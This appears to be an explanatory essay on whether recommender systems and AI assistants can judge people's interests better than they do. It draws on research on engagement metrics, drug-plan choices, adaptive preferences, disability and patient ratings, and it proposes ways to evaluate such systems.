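A recommender predicts what a user will do with each item it could show, turns the predictions into a score, and ranks the items by score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the version Twitter (now X) used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

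Systems often learn these scores from pairs of items. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, who mostly work for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, use a common formula. If a person's behaviour favoured video i over video j, the system's error on that pair is:

*error = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(score of j − score of i)) )*

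The fraction inside the brackets is the probability the system assigns to the person preferring i. Suppose the nurse watched a clip about a rescued dog to the end and skipped a cooking clip, but the system had scored the dog clip at 1 and the cooking clip at 2. It gave the dog clip only a 27% chance of being preferred, so its error is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 73% and the error falls to 0.31. After many such corrections, the scores predict behaviour well, but "preferred" here means only that she watched one clip and skipped the other.

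Engineers then test the system offline by hiding part of each user's history and checking how high the system ranks the hidden items. If the clip the nurse watched appears in the system's top ten in 90 of 100 tests, its hit rate at ten is 90%. *NEXT* (2026), a paper about a recommender for short videos, criticizes such measures for rewarding a system that repeats what people did before. If the app never showed the nurse a clip about sleeping after night shifts, a system that ranks that clip first gets no credit, even if she would have been grateful for it.

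The more trusted test is a live trial, in which the company randomly gives some users the new system and compares them with users who keep the old one. *NEXT* reports a 0.53% rise in watching time from a trial on a platform with about 100 million users. *OneRec* (2025) reports a rise of 1.68% on Kuaishou. For someone who watches for an hour a day, these gains come to about 19 seconds and one minute a day.

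Both trials show that people watched more. The companies usually treat this as evidence that people were better served, even when they know the two can differ. *MTRec* (2025) points out that clicking on a video doesn't mean the user was satisfied after watching it, but still uses a 7% increase in viewing time as evidence that its recommendations improved. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) includes time in the app, videos viewed and likes among its "user satisfaction metrics".

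How long people watch also depends on what they are shown. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% in the campaign week, and use at night rose by nearly 15%. So a system that predicts the nurse's next thirty clips is accurate about what she will do with a particular feed at a particular hour.

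### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. The host's conclusion would be safer with a bowl of salad. The paper's model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the platform's mistake comes from inferring what people want from what they do, not from greed.

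They treat each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and the considered self thinks about whether the session is worth the time. In a simplified version of the model, each item is worth v to the considered self and costs c = 1, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, another follows with probability q. A session then lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and is worth

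*(v − c) / (1 − q)*

On feed A, each item is worth 0.8 to the nurse, or −0.2 net, and another item follows 95% of the time. She watches 20 items on average, so the session is worth −0.2 × 20 = −4 to her. On feed B, each item is worth 1.5, or 0.5 net, and another follows 80% of the time. She watches 5 items on average, so the session is worth 0.5 × 5 = +2.5. A system that picks the feed she will watch most will correctly predict that she watches four times as much on feed A, and will pick it. More data or a larger model would only make it more certain to pick feed A, even though feed B is better for her.

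The simplification leaves out one thing the nurse could do, which is never to open feed A. In the full model, the considered self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if it expects a loss. The full model also separates two reasons for watching another item. Now q is the probability that her considered self is still interested after each item, and p is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before her considered self can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Once her considered interest runs out, she keeps watching for as long as the impulsive self is hooked, gaining nothing and paying 1 per item:

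*items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*value of the session = (v − c)/(1 − q) − pc/(1 − p)*

Feed B had no moreishness, so p was 0. The platform could lengthen her sessions on it in two ways.

| Feed B | Items per session | Value to her considered self |
|---|---|---|
| As it was (v = 1.5, q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| With items that hold her interest longer (q = 0.867) | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| With items that are harder to stop watching (p = 0.714) | 7.5 | 0 |

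A log of session lengths would look the same after either change. If the platform raised p any further, her sessions would have negative value for her and she would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose items that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Her sessions are worth most at p = 0.5, when she watches 6 items and gains 3.5. Her sessions are longest at about p = 0.86, when she watches 11 and gains nothing. Up to p = 0.5, she is better off the more she watches, so a platform that optimizes for watching time would serve her well. But it can't tell from her sessions when to stop increasing p.

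This model counts only the values of the nurse's considered self as her real preferences, which is an assumption about what is good for her. A hedonist would instead ask how she felt while watching the thirty videos, including the last ten, and might find that she enjoyed them more than she admits the next day.

### Evidence from users

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether people have the kind of conflict the model describes. The experiment included about 2,000 American adults and six platforms in 2020, according to a Brookings policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*. When participants received a temporary reward for using social media less, their use stayed lower after the reward ended, which suggests that it was partly habitual. Participants also used social media substantially less when they could limit their own future screen time, which a person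 with no inner conflict would have little reason to do.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which would be about 19 minutes for someone who spends an hour a day on it. The figure is an average and depends on their economic model, but the limits people set on their own use are good evidence by themselves, because people chose them in advance.

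The experiment also helps explain how someone could end up on feed A. Participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the nurse might open the app expecting to watch five clips and watch twenty. The app could predict this better than she does, and telling her might be useful. But she knows that she would rather have slept, which her viewing history doesn't show. If the app also recorded the limits she sets, it would learn more about what she wants than it would from another year of her viewing history.

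Milli and colleagues compared behaviour with what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (0.47) and made readers feel angrier (0.27), though also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's own trials had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, but it was barely better at showing users what they said they wanted, and it did worse at this for political tweets.

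Users liked the algorithm's selection about as much as a plain list of recent tweets, so the study doesn't support the popular view that such feeds give people what they hate. It does show that a system can get much better at holding people's attention without getting much better at giving them what they value. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them.

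Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found a similar gap between people's feeds and their broader values. Researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard list of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts from accounts they followed with the posts in their algorithmic feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, suggests that the algorithm learns especially from replies, and people often reply because they are angry. However, a clash of values is weaker evidence than a user's rating of a post, because someone who cares about refugees, for example, may want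 to read what their opponents are writing.

### Ranking by what people say

If behaviour misleads, a system can instead ask people and rank by their answers. Li and colleagues showed the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under some videos on a short-video platform, and trained the ranking system on the answers together with the usual data on behaviour. They ran it for seven days on about 5% of the platform's traffic. On one part of the platform, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65%. Watching time rose by 0.56%.

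In this trial, people's stated satisfaction and their viewing improved together, as in the part of the model where both rise. Li and colleagues had also found that people watched more of the videos they called satisfying and less of those they called unsatisfying. Watching is therefore some evidence of satisfaction, at least as people feel it at the time. But the question could appear after seven seconds of a video, so it measured a passing reaction. The nurse might tap "satisfied" under each of thirty clips and later regret the hour spent watching them.

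Other trials went less well. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described what they wanted to see in an interview, and software built each of them a feed from it. They preferred the new feed to the standard one 40% of the time and the standard one 38% of the time. They had strong feelings for or against the new feed more often than people who had specified a feed by hand. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two versions of their own feed and said which contained more of a value they held. That tests whether the software can find posts that express a value, but not whether seeing them makes the person better off.

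The largest of the recent experiments ranked posts by the researchers' idea of good content. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants had either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users reported slightly worse experiences and their wellbeing didn't measurably change. The alternatives may have been good for the country, but by a hedonist's standard they showed no sign of being better for the people reading them.

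### Considered answers can be wrong too

A defender of engagement data can reply that people's answers are no closer to their interests than their clicks are. People may describe the person they would like to be, saying they want documentaries and then enjoying the football clips. The 40–38 result fits this objection, since a careful interview about what people wanted did hardly better than the ordinary feed.

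Some of the evidence for a gap between what people say they want and what they do also depends on how researchers define the gap. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and asked them to divide a budget of coins among the kinds of content they wanted in their ideal feed. It counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after allotting it at most one coin, or 10% of the feed. By that definition, someone who wants a tenth of her feed to be gossip and clicks on one gossip post out of eight shows a gap, even though she has done roughly what she said.

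People's considered answers can also reflect their prejudices. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by that user's own ratings, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. They had only those twenty or so tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a larger pool might have included civil posts by opponents that users would have welcomed. Still, if the nurse would be better off understanding people she disagrees with, a feed built on her ratings could serve her worse than one built on her clicks.

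These are good reasons not to treat stated wants as the truth about a person's interests. But a system that uses both stated wants and behaviour can detect errors that behaviour alone would hide. Suppose that watching time overstates how much people value outrage by 2 points on a 10-point scale. Another billion views would make the estimate more precise without revealing the error. If individual survey answers are typically off by 3 points in random directions, the average of 100 answers is typically off by only 3/√100 = 0.3 points, so even a small survey would reveal a 2-point error. This works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and if their errors don't all tend in the same direction.

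When the nurse's clicks and answers disagree, an evaluator also knows where to look for further evidence, such as how she rates the evening the next day. Neither source is automatically more reliable, but on an informed-desire theory, an answer given after reflection is usually better evidence than a click. Feeds may change her opinions as well as cater to them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that users randomly switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more engaged and somewhat more conservative.

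In practice, platforms have very few answers from any one person. Li and colleagues asked their question on about 0.5% of views, and people responded less than 2% of the time, or fewer than one answer per 10,000 views (0.005 × 0.02). If the nurse watched 100 clips a day, she would answer about once every 100 days. The system would have to work out what satisfies her mostly from other people's answers, so its estimate of her satisfaction would be close to a type-level prediction, even though its prediction of what she watches was personal.

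### Where outsiders choose better

People also make mistakes when they have the options in front of them, and some of these mistakes are easy to measure. Older Americans can buy prescription drug insurance through Medicare Part D, a public programme in which private companies offer competing plans. The buyer pays a premium, which is a fixed price for the insurance, and part of the cost of her drugs, known as out-of-pocket costs.

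Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, matched people's drug claims to the plans they could have chosen and found that people gave much more weight to premiums than to expected out-of-pocket costs. Suppose a man would pay a $300 premium and $900 out of pocket under one plan, for a total of $1,200, and a $500 premium and $500 out of pocket under another, for a total of $1,000. If he counts each dollar of out-of-pocket cost as only 20 cents, the first plan looks like $300 + $180 = $480 and the second like $500 + $100 = $600, so he picks the first and pays $200 more than he would have under the second.

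A wish for safety probably doesn't explain why he chose a plan that costs more on average, because people placed almost no value on protection from a very expensive year. They also paid for plan features that didn't reduce their own expenses or risk. Abaluck and Gruber calculate that welfare would have been 27% higher if everybody had chosen rationally, assuming that the plans and their prices stayed the same.

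They also estimate that people would probably have been better off choosing from only the three plans with the lowest average cost. This rule uses no information about the individual, so it would improve on people's own choices with only a type-level prediction. But it might remove the best plan for someone who takes an unusual drug.

A critical comment in the same journal, also titled *Choice inconsistencies among the elderly* (2016), found that 79% of enrolment decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied the basic axioms of consumer theory, on the assumption that people had full information. A model without psychological biases also predicted people's later choices better. These findings count against the claim that nearly everyone was confused, and anyone who calls a particular choice a mistake has to rule out a sensible reason for it. But a man who always takes the lowest premium, whatever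 his prescriptions, is consistent even if his choice costs him more overall, and correctly predicting that he will do it again doesn't establish that it is good for him.

Other economists thought that the mistakes were mostly made by people new to the programme, who would improve. In *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, Abaluck and Gruber followed people's choices over time using government records. The savings people missed by not choosing the cheapest plan grew over the years, mainly because premiums and other costs changed. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that neither individuals nor groups of new enrollees learned much.

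An outsider has an advantage here partly because the two agree on the goal: hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same drugs. The outsider can also do the arithmetic for every plan without tiring. Neither requires insight into the person's mind, so a pharmacist with a calculator would have the same advantage.

These results come from calculations about choices people had already made. They show how much room there was for better advice, but not how many people would take it or how far off a given program's estimate of next year's prescriptions would be.

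### How far choice engines reach

Sunstein's Choice Engines generalise this case. For a drug plan, a Choice Engine would calculate each plan's yearly cost from a list of prescriptions and recommend the cheapest, perhaps with an allowance for risk. The same kind of calculation applies to his example of a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more and saves about $800 a year for ten years.

Even the best choice of car depends on something the buyer knows. If she is moving abroad in six months and has to give the car away, she will save $400 on fuel but lose $400 overall. A program that assumes she will keep the car for ten years, instead of asking her, will put "Best For You" on the wrong one.

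Risk is harder to handle. Suppose plan X costs exactly $1,000 a year, while plan Y costs $800 in nine years out of ten and $2,300 in the tenth. Plan Y costs 0.9 × $800 + 0.1 × $2,300 = $950 on average, so a program that minimises average cost will recommend it. Someone with no savings might sensibly pay the extra $50 a year to avoid a bill of $2,300. The program could include a question about her savings, but it would still need a measure of how much she minds the risk, and the drug-plan studies give reason to doubt that her past choices would provide one.

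Other decisions leave less of the question to calculation.

| Decision | What a program can calculate | What it still needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Drug plan | The yearly cost of each plan for her prescriptions | How much she would pay to avoid a very bad year |
| Car | Fuel, repairs and resale value | How long she will keep it, and what she needs it to carry |
| Pension contributions | The likely income in retirement from each amount saved | How much she needs the money now |
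| Evening on a video app | How long she will watch | Whether she will be glad she did |
| Ward or office | Pay, travelling time and some of the effect on her sleep | How much the ward team matters to her, and her promise to the trainees |

A program can most clearly know better than the person in the first two rows, because the calculation covers nearly everything that matters and the result can be checked against later bills. In the pension case, the program can correct a worker who doesn't realise how slowly small savings grow, but it has less to teach one who understands that and still wants the money now.

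A video recommender works like a Choice Engine, but with watching time in place of cost. People agree that a lower bill for the same drugs is better. The app scores thirty clips above two, but the nurse may not think thirty are better, and after a night shift her answer may depend on whether someone asks her at nine in the morning or four in the afternoon.

A program could find a real mistake in how the nurse compares the ward and the office. Suppose she thinks the office would pay $3,000 a year less. The program checks her payslips, finds that she has counted a night allowance that ends in the spring anyway, and puts the gap at $1,000. Its estimate of what the move would cost her is more accurate than hers. But if she then says that she would have given up $3,000 to get away from nights, or that she would stay on the ward for half the salary, the correction hasn't changed which job is better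 for her. An evaluator should credit the program with correcting a $2,000 error and look for other evidence that it can judge which job is better for her.

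## Judging whether preferences have adapted to poor options

Outsiders who claim to know a person's interests better than she does usually think she has learned to want too little. They are seldom disputing arithmetic like the nurse's, which a program can correct. For example, a woman who has always eaten last may say she isn't hungry, and a man who has only ever found dull jobs may say interesting work is overrated. Both may be sincere, and may repeat their answers every time an evaluator asks.

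Philosophers call a preference adaptive if the person has come to want less because their options have been poor. They disagree about how to recognise adaptive preferences, but any AI system that tells people they want too little relies on some way of recognising them, whether or not its designers chose it.

### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour grapes* (1982), named after Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would say the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

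By Elster's causal test, a preference is adaptive if the lack of an option made the person think less of it, through a process she wasn't aware of. A fox who admitted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately learned to like sweeter fruit on a lower branch would not have an adaptive preference. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) mentions another warning sign, that the new preference doesn't fit the fox's other beliefs, such as how sweet he thinks fruit should be.

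An AI system with a long record of a person's messages could be good at applying this test. Someone may have praised a job until the employer rejected her, then criticized it a week later. She may not remember the order of events, but the dates on her messages would show it.

The test also catches sensible adjustments. Martha Nussbaum points out that people who dreamed as children of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player usually come to want something else. They often don't notice the change, and nobody distrusts their adult career preferences because of it. Some philosophers therefore let the person judge. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would have no reason left to call them sour. But an adult can say "I gave up opera because I wasn't good enough" and be just as fond of her present job.

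### Judging a preference by its content

The economist Amartya Sen used a 1944 survey of widows and widowers in India, taken after the Great Bengal Famine, to argue against relying on people's own satisfaction. Only 2.5% of the widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although the widows had more malnutrition and related illness. Women were used to giving up food for their husbands and children, and expected less. Some widows may also have seen no point in complaining to a surveyor. Either way, an outsider who weighed the widows would have had better evidence of their health than their answers provided.

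Nussbaum thinks we need a theory of what is worth having, not of how wants arise, to judge cases like this. She discusses videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women more of their options. We think the videos improved women's preferences, she argues, because we already value self-respect and economic independence. If the videos had taught women to hide at home all day, we wouldn't call the result progress, however well informed the women were. So Nussbaum discounts a habitual preference for doing without something on her list of central human capabilities, but not a habitual preference for having it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, she accepts that the list includes many things that women have not wanted for themselves.

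This risks being circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on the list, but if she discounts the views of anyone willing to do without an item, nobody's disagreement can show that the item doesn't belong there.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes the complaint that the widows' preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them from the complaint that those preferences are a poor guide to what a just society would give them. Only the first is about whether an outsider knows a widow's interests better than she does. A widow who feeds her children first may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her in old age. Her choice may then serve her interests as well as her circumstances allow, though it's still no reason to treat widowers first. So an outsider can be right that she deserves more food but wrong that she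 has misjudged her own good.

The claim that the fox's preference is bad for him means that he would be better off if he both wanted the grapes and got them. If he wants them but doesn't get them, he may be worse off than before. So on a desire theory, an assistant that talks someone into wanting a better job does her no good unless she can also get one.

### Khader's account

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women in poor countries, proposes a definition that doesn't require the person to be irrational or unaware. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, which reviews her book, a preference is adaptive in her sense if it meets three conditions:

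1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
2. The person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader keeps "basic flourishing" deliberately vague and wants outsiders to fill in the details by talking with the people concerned. She avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims. The third condition is close to a prediction, so an outsider who calls a preference adaptive should be willing to find out whether it changes.

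Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. First, they may treat a choice as showing what a person wants overall, when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. A log of choices shows only how someone ranked the options she had. Second, outsiders may miss a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband, because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused. An outsider who looked only at her health might conclude that she doesn't value it. Third, outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well.

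*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics who appeal to adaptive preferences rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is. If wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, that easily explains why poor women are badly off. Khader's reviewer has a similar doubt about her claim that a person can choose rationally and still have an adaptive preference. The reviewer asks why we shouldn't simply say that such a person chose well from bad options. In those cases she needs better options, and an outsider knows nothing about what is good for her that she doesn't already know.

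Calling people's preferences "adaptive" can also do harm. It often implies that the people are defective as agents, and the label is usually given to those whom others already ignore. Khader rejects the view that they lack autonomy, partly because it suggests that the fault lies in their attitudes rather than their deprivation. The reviewer replies that this infers what is true from what it would be decent or useful to say.

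### Disabled people who say their lives are good

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that outsiders misuse the idea of adapted preferences when they apply it to disabled people who say they are doing well. As Barnes reads Nussbaum's test, disabled people lack a basic good such as bodily health, so any who are content with their lives must have adapted to something worse. Barnes replies that whether disability makes a life worse is the question in dispute, so outsiders need independent evidence that it does before they dismiss this testimony (*Disability and Well-Being*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026).

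Nussbaum's own list shows how an outsider's standard can be wrong. Early versions included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people couldn't flourish. She broadened the item around 2000 so that people could meet it with whatever senses they have, in recognition of how well many disabled people live.

Much of their testimony is about what they do, which others can check. Connie Panzarino, a therapist and artist, wrote in 1990 that she was mostly paralysed and needed someone to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a private practice, owned her home, sat on several boards, made art with her mouth and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. An AI system with only her medical records would have a detailed account of what she couldn't do but no information about these dinners.

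Reports of good lives don't prove that disability makes no difference. A 2023 review by Avram Hiller found that in most studies disabled people rate their wellbeing somewhat lower than other people do, and people with certain disabilities rate it much lower. He argues that discrimination doesn't explain all of the difference, but he finds strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. A person who says her life is good is describing a life she knows. She has less of an advantage over an outsider in judging whether it is no worse than it would have been without the disability, because she hasn't lived that other life.

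### Patients' ratings and the public's

Health economists rate states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* compares the values that people with chronic low back pain gave their own health with those of the general public. The patients' values were 0.069 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.063 to 0.076). For such patients, a difference of 0.03 is large enough to matter. Over ten years, a gap of 0.069 adds up to about eight months of full health.

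The same article cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies by Peeters and colleagues, which also found higher values among patients. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* mentions a smaller, earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference. So the gap is common, but its size depends on the illness and on who answers. In the back-pain study, it also varied with characteristics such as age.

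Patients may rate life with an illness higher than healthy people do because they have adapted, perhaps by lowering their standards, or because healthy people misjudge what illness is like. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review of the arguments, collects support for both explanations. Healthy people are prone to focalism, thinking mostly about what an illness takes away. Peter Ubel and colleagues give the example of a woman with multiple sclerosis who has learned that the disease makes small daily frustrations easier to bear. Healthy people are unlikely to think of that when they imagine having the disease.

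The two readings can both be true. *Adaptation and illness severity*, citing work by Ubel and colleagues, suggests that healthy people undervalue life with an illness partly because they underestimate how far patients adapt. If so, the patients have adapted and the healthy people are also wrong. Whether adaptation leaves a patient better off depends on how she has adapted and on the standard used to judge what is good for her.

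| How the patient has adapted | If pleasure is what counts | If getting what she wants counts | If a list of goods counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds new ways to do what she values | Better off if she enjoys them | Better off | Better off if what she does is on the list |
| She replaces her old goals with ones she can reach | Better off if she is less frustrated | Better off | No better off for that reason alone |
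| She gets used to discomfort | Better off | Better off if she wanted to feel it less | No better off unless the list includes pleasure |
| She compares herself with other patients | Better off only if she also feels better | No better off for that reason alone | No better off for that reason alone |

Suppose an outsider predicts that a patient will rate her days at 4 out of 10, and she rates them at 7. His forecast is wrong, whatever the reason for her rating. He can still argue that the 7 overstates how well her life is going. On a hedonist standard, he would have to show that her rating doesn't match how she feels. On a list theory, he would have to name the good that she lacks and show that she doesn't get it in some other way.

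*Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* warns that a treatment can look less valuable when patients rate their own condition favourably. If the public rates a condition at 0.70 and patients rate it at 0.769, where 1 is full health, a complete cure is worth 0.30 a year by the public's ratings and 0.231 by the patients', which is 23% less.

### What outsiders would choose for themselves

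Outsiders may also misjudge people because they judge by their own tastes. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) let 600 students in Cologne and Maastricht decide for somebody else between €15 for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. In one round, the other person didn't know the odds, but the student was told which option that person would take if he did. The student could let him choose without knowing the odds or pick for him, and 188 of them picked for him.

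Among those 188, the other person's preference for the safe €15 made the architect about 25 percentage points more likely to impose it, and the architect's own preference added about 13 points. The experiment doesn't establish that the two preferences mattered equally. Grossmann describes their influences as similar because the difference between them could be due to chance, but the effect of the architects' own preferences could also be due to chance, and the best estimate of it is half the size of the other.

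Grossmann also fitted a model in which an architect scores each option as

*w × (1 if the architect prefers it, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × (1 if the other person prefers it, otherwise 0)*

An architect who cared only about what the other person wanted would have a *w* of 0, but the estimate was 0.43 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). When the two people disagree, the other person's option therefore scores 0.57 and the architect's scores 0.43. Given the randomness Grossmann estimates in the architects' decisions, they would impose the other person's option only about 53% of the time.

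Projection doesn't explain why, of the 23 architects who preferred the lottery and decided for someone who also preferred it, 11 imposed the safe €15. Grossmann suggests that they may have feared feeling responsible if the lottery paid nothing. An adviser with the same fear would hesitate to tell anyone to aim higher.

The architects were students making small decisions, and an AI system may behave differently. An evaluator can run a similar test on an AI system by first asking which of two jobs it would recommend to someone it knows nothing about. The evaluator then gives it the settled, informed preferences of many people, half of whom want the other job, and counts how often it still recommends its first choice to that half.

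### A case of low aspiration

Rosa is a healthcare assistant on the nurse's ward, where she washes and feeds patients. The hospital will pay for her to train as a nurse, but she says she has never wanted to. Her AI assistant has 15 years of her messages and concludes that she has learned to aim too low. An evaluator can check that conclusion with four questions.

*Did constraint shape the preference?* At 19, Rosa applied to nursing school twice, and the school rejected her both times because she lacked a maths qualification. Within a month, she was telling friends that nurses only fill in forms. She looks a lot like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, and the assistant has found something that she may have forgotten.

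Her history is still weak evidence of what she would want now. Suppose that 25 of every 100 healthcare assistants who say they have no interest in nursing would accept a funded place with help in maths, and that 15 of those 25 once applied to nursing school, as did 15 of the other 75. On these figures, half of the past applicants would accept, so Rosa's applications raise the probability that she would accept only from 25% to 50%. Her remark about forms also has some basis, since the nurse on her ward spends five hours of an eight-hour shift on paperwork and alarms.

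*Does the preference survive new options and information?* The option has to be real, because Rosa may answer a hypothetical offer differently. The hospital could offer her the place, paid study time and a maths course, and let her follow a nurse for a week. If she then accepts, her earlier "no" was to nursing on the terms she thought were available. If she refuses, her reason matters. She may want to be a nurse but want even more to spend her evenings caring for her father. Or she may like washing and talking to patients better than what nurses do, in which case her life is good in a different way and the assistant was wrong to think it deprived.

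A single new option may not change a person's preferences. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after they get access to small loans. A loan may change a woman's income without changing what her neighbours respect. Similarly, a funded place wouldn't remove Rosa's fear of failing maths in front of a class of 20-year-olds.

The evaluator can show Rosa her old messages and ask whether she still endorses her preference now that she knows its history. She might say, "I was hurt, and then I found out that I liked this job," which gives her preference a better basis than the fox's. Or she might say that she had forgotten how much she wanted to be a nurse. The evaluator should show her the messages themselves, not the assistant's summary, because people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted false accounts of what they had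 chosen. The evaluator also needs her answer from before she saw the messages.

If the assistant treats her endorsement as further evidence that she has adapted, it makes the same mistake as a therapist who treats a patient's disagreement as a symptom.

A language model learns what counts as a good life from what people have written and from the ratings its developers collect. If many of those people went to university, the model may treat any qualification as a step up. An evaluator can test for this by reversing the case, using a hospital manager who applied for jobs with patients, failed to get one, and now says she never wanted that sort of work. If the assistant calls Rosa's preference adaptive but not the manager's, it is probably judging by status. The evaluator can also add to Rosa's record that she uses a wheelchair, change nothing else, and see whether the assistant gives less weight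 to her statement that she is happy.

Whether Rosa's preference is adaptive depends on the theory. By Elster's test it may well be. By Khader's it isn't, whatever its history, because a healthcare assistant can have a good life. If the standard is informed desire, the AI assistant could still be right that Rosa would want to train if she knew she could pass maths. It would have good evidence for this if she passed the course, took the place, and still preferred nursing a year after qualifying. Even then, the evaluator should ask colleagues who turned the offer down whether they are glad they did, since people can end up glad of either choice.

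An outsider's claim that a person's preference has adapted to poor options is strongest when the person herself would consider the result harmful, when the evidence of harm doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her life, and when her preference changes once she has a real alternative. The widows' malnutrition clearly meets the second condition, and probably the first. To test the third, someone would have had to give their families enough food for everyone. If a widow still ate last, the outsider would know more than she did about her weight, but would have to ask her why she ate last.

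## Testing a model against the person

Offering Rosa a real place on a nursing course would test one judgement about one person. To find out whether an assistant generally judges people's interests better than they do, an evaluator needs a head-to-head test, in which the person and the model predict the same later outcome and the evaluator scores both against it. It has five steps:

1. Choose the domain, the standard of good and the later outcome that will serve as the criterion, and decide how to score misses.
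2. Ask the person for a forecast before she has seen the model's.
3. Give the model her records as they stand that day, and store its forecast where she can't see it.
4. Wait until the outcome exists.
5. Measure the outcome without reminding her of her forecast, and score both forecasts.

The forecasts and the later measurement should use the same wording, since people in the election studies looked worse at forecasting when the two questions differed.

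In a test, the model should have every record it would have in ordinary use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested film recommenders against the people who use them. One recommender's predictions correlated at 0.42 with people's later ratings when it lacked their most recent ratings, and at 0.54 when it had them. Leaving out those recent ratings would have overstated people's lead over the recommender.

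### What to score against

| Criterion | Standard it suits best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What she later chooses | Actual desire | Habit or temptation may drive the choice, as with the thirty videos |
| How she later says she feels | Hedonism, or life satisfaction if she rates her life as a whole | She feels the effects of only one option |
| What she chooses again after full information | Informed desire | Somebody has to decide which facts to show her, and showing them may change what she wants |
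| Whether she is later glad of the choice | Life satisfaction | She might have been equally glad of the other option |
| Outcomes after a lottery assigns the options | Any standard with a measurable outcome | It compares groups, so it can't show what was best for her |

The second row gives the most common criterion and its most serious gap. If the nurse moves and rates her sixth month in the office at 62 out of 100, nobody learns what rating she would have given the ward. People are also more likely to try things they expect to like. In Chen and colleagues' data, people later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. If someone wrongly expects to hate a film and never watches it, the scores don't include her mistake.

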